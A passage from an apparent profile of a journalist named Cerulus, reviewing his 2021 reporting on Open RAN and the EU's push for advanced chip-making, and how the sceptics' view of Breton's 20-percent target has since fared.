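In January 2021, Cerulus wrote a story on Open RAN, a mobile network technology that lets operators combine equipment from different makers. Operators have traditionally bought the radio part of a network as a package from one company, which makes it expensive to switch. Open RAN could reduce their dependence on any single supplier, including China's Huawei. But it could also hurt Ericsson and Nokia, the two big European suppliers, so it was not obvious that it would make Europe more independent. This story is less well documented, and no available summary records which side of the argument his sources took.

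In May 2021 he reported on European chip-making. His article is also poorly documented, but more is known about the dispute. Thierry Breton, the European commissioner for industry, wanted Europe to double its share of world production from about 10 percent within a decade and to make 2-nanometre chips, the most advanced generation then planned, by 2030. The South China Morning Post's *Europe wants Intel and TSMC to help bring advanced chip-making back* reported that Breton thought Europe had been naive to outsource so much of the industry. Europe's share had been 44 percent in 1990.

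The think tank Interface disagreed with the plan. Its policy brief *The lack of semiconductor manufacturing in Europe* (2021) argued that pursuing a 2-nanometre plant was futile because it would cost tens of billions of euros and need enough customers to survive. Europe's carmakers and industrial firms mostly buy older kinds of chip.

Results so far have supported the sceptics. The EU adopted Breton's target of 20 percent by 2030, but Europe's share was 8.1 percent in 2024, according to Fortune's *German dream of becoming a global chip superpower is fading fast* (2025). In 2024, Intel dropped its plan for an advanced plant, citing financial problems and lack of demand. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC did invest in a German factory, but to make chips for cars, according to CEPA's *Europe pursues new AI chip dream*. The debate has since resumed over a second Chips Act. German Marshall Fund's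 *Can the Chips Act 2.0 Finally Match Resources to Rhetoric?* warns that the EU may again concentrate on advanced chips that don't match its needs or abilities.

It is even harder to tell which stories Cerulus worked on after he became an editor in March 2022. He may well have written or edited stories about Huawei, the EU's AI Act and digital sovereignty, which all fell within or close to his desk's subjects, but no source found so far links him to a particular story.
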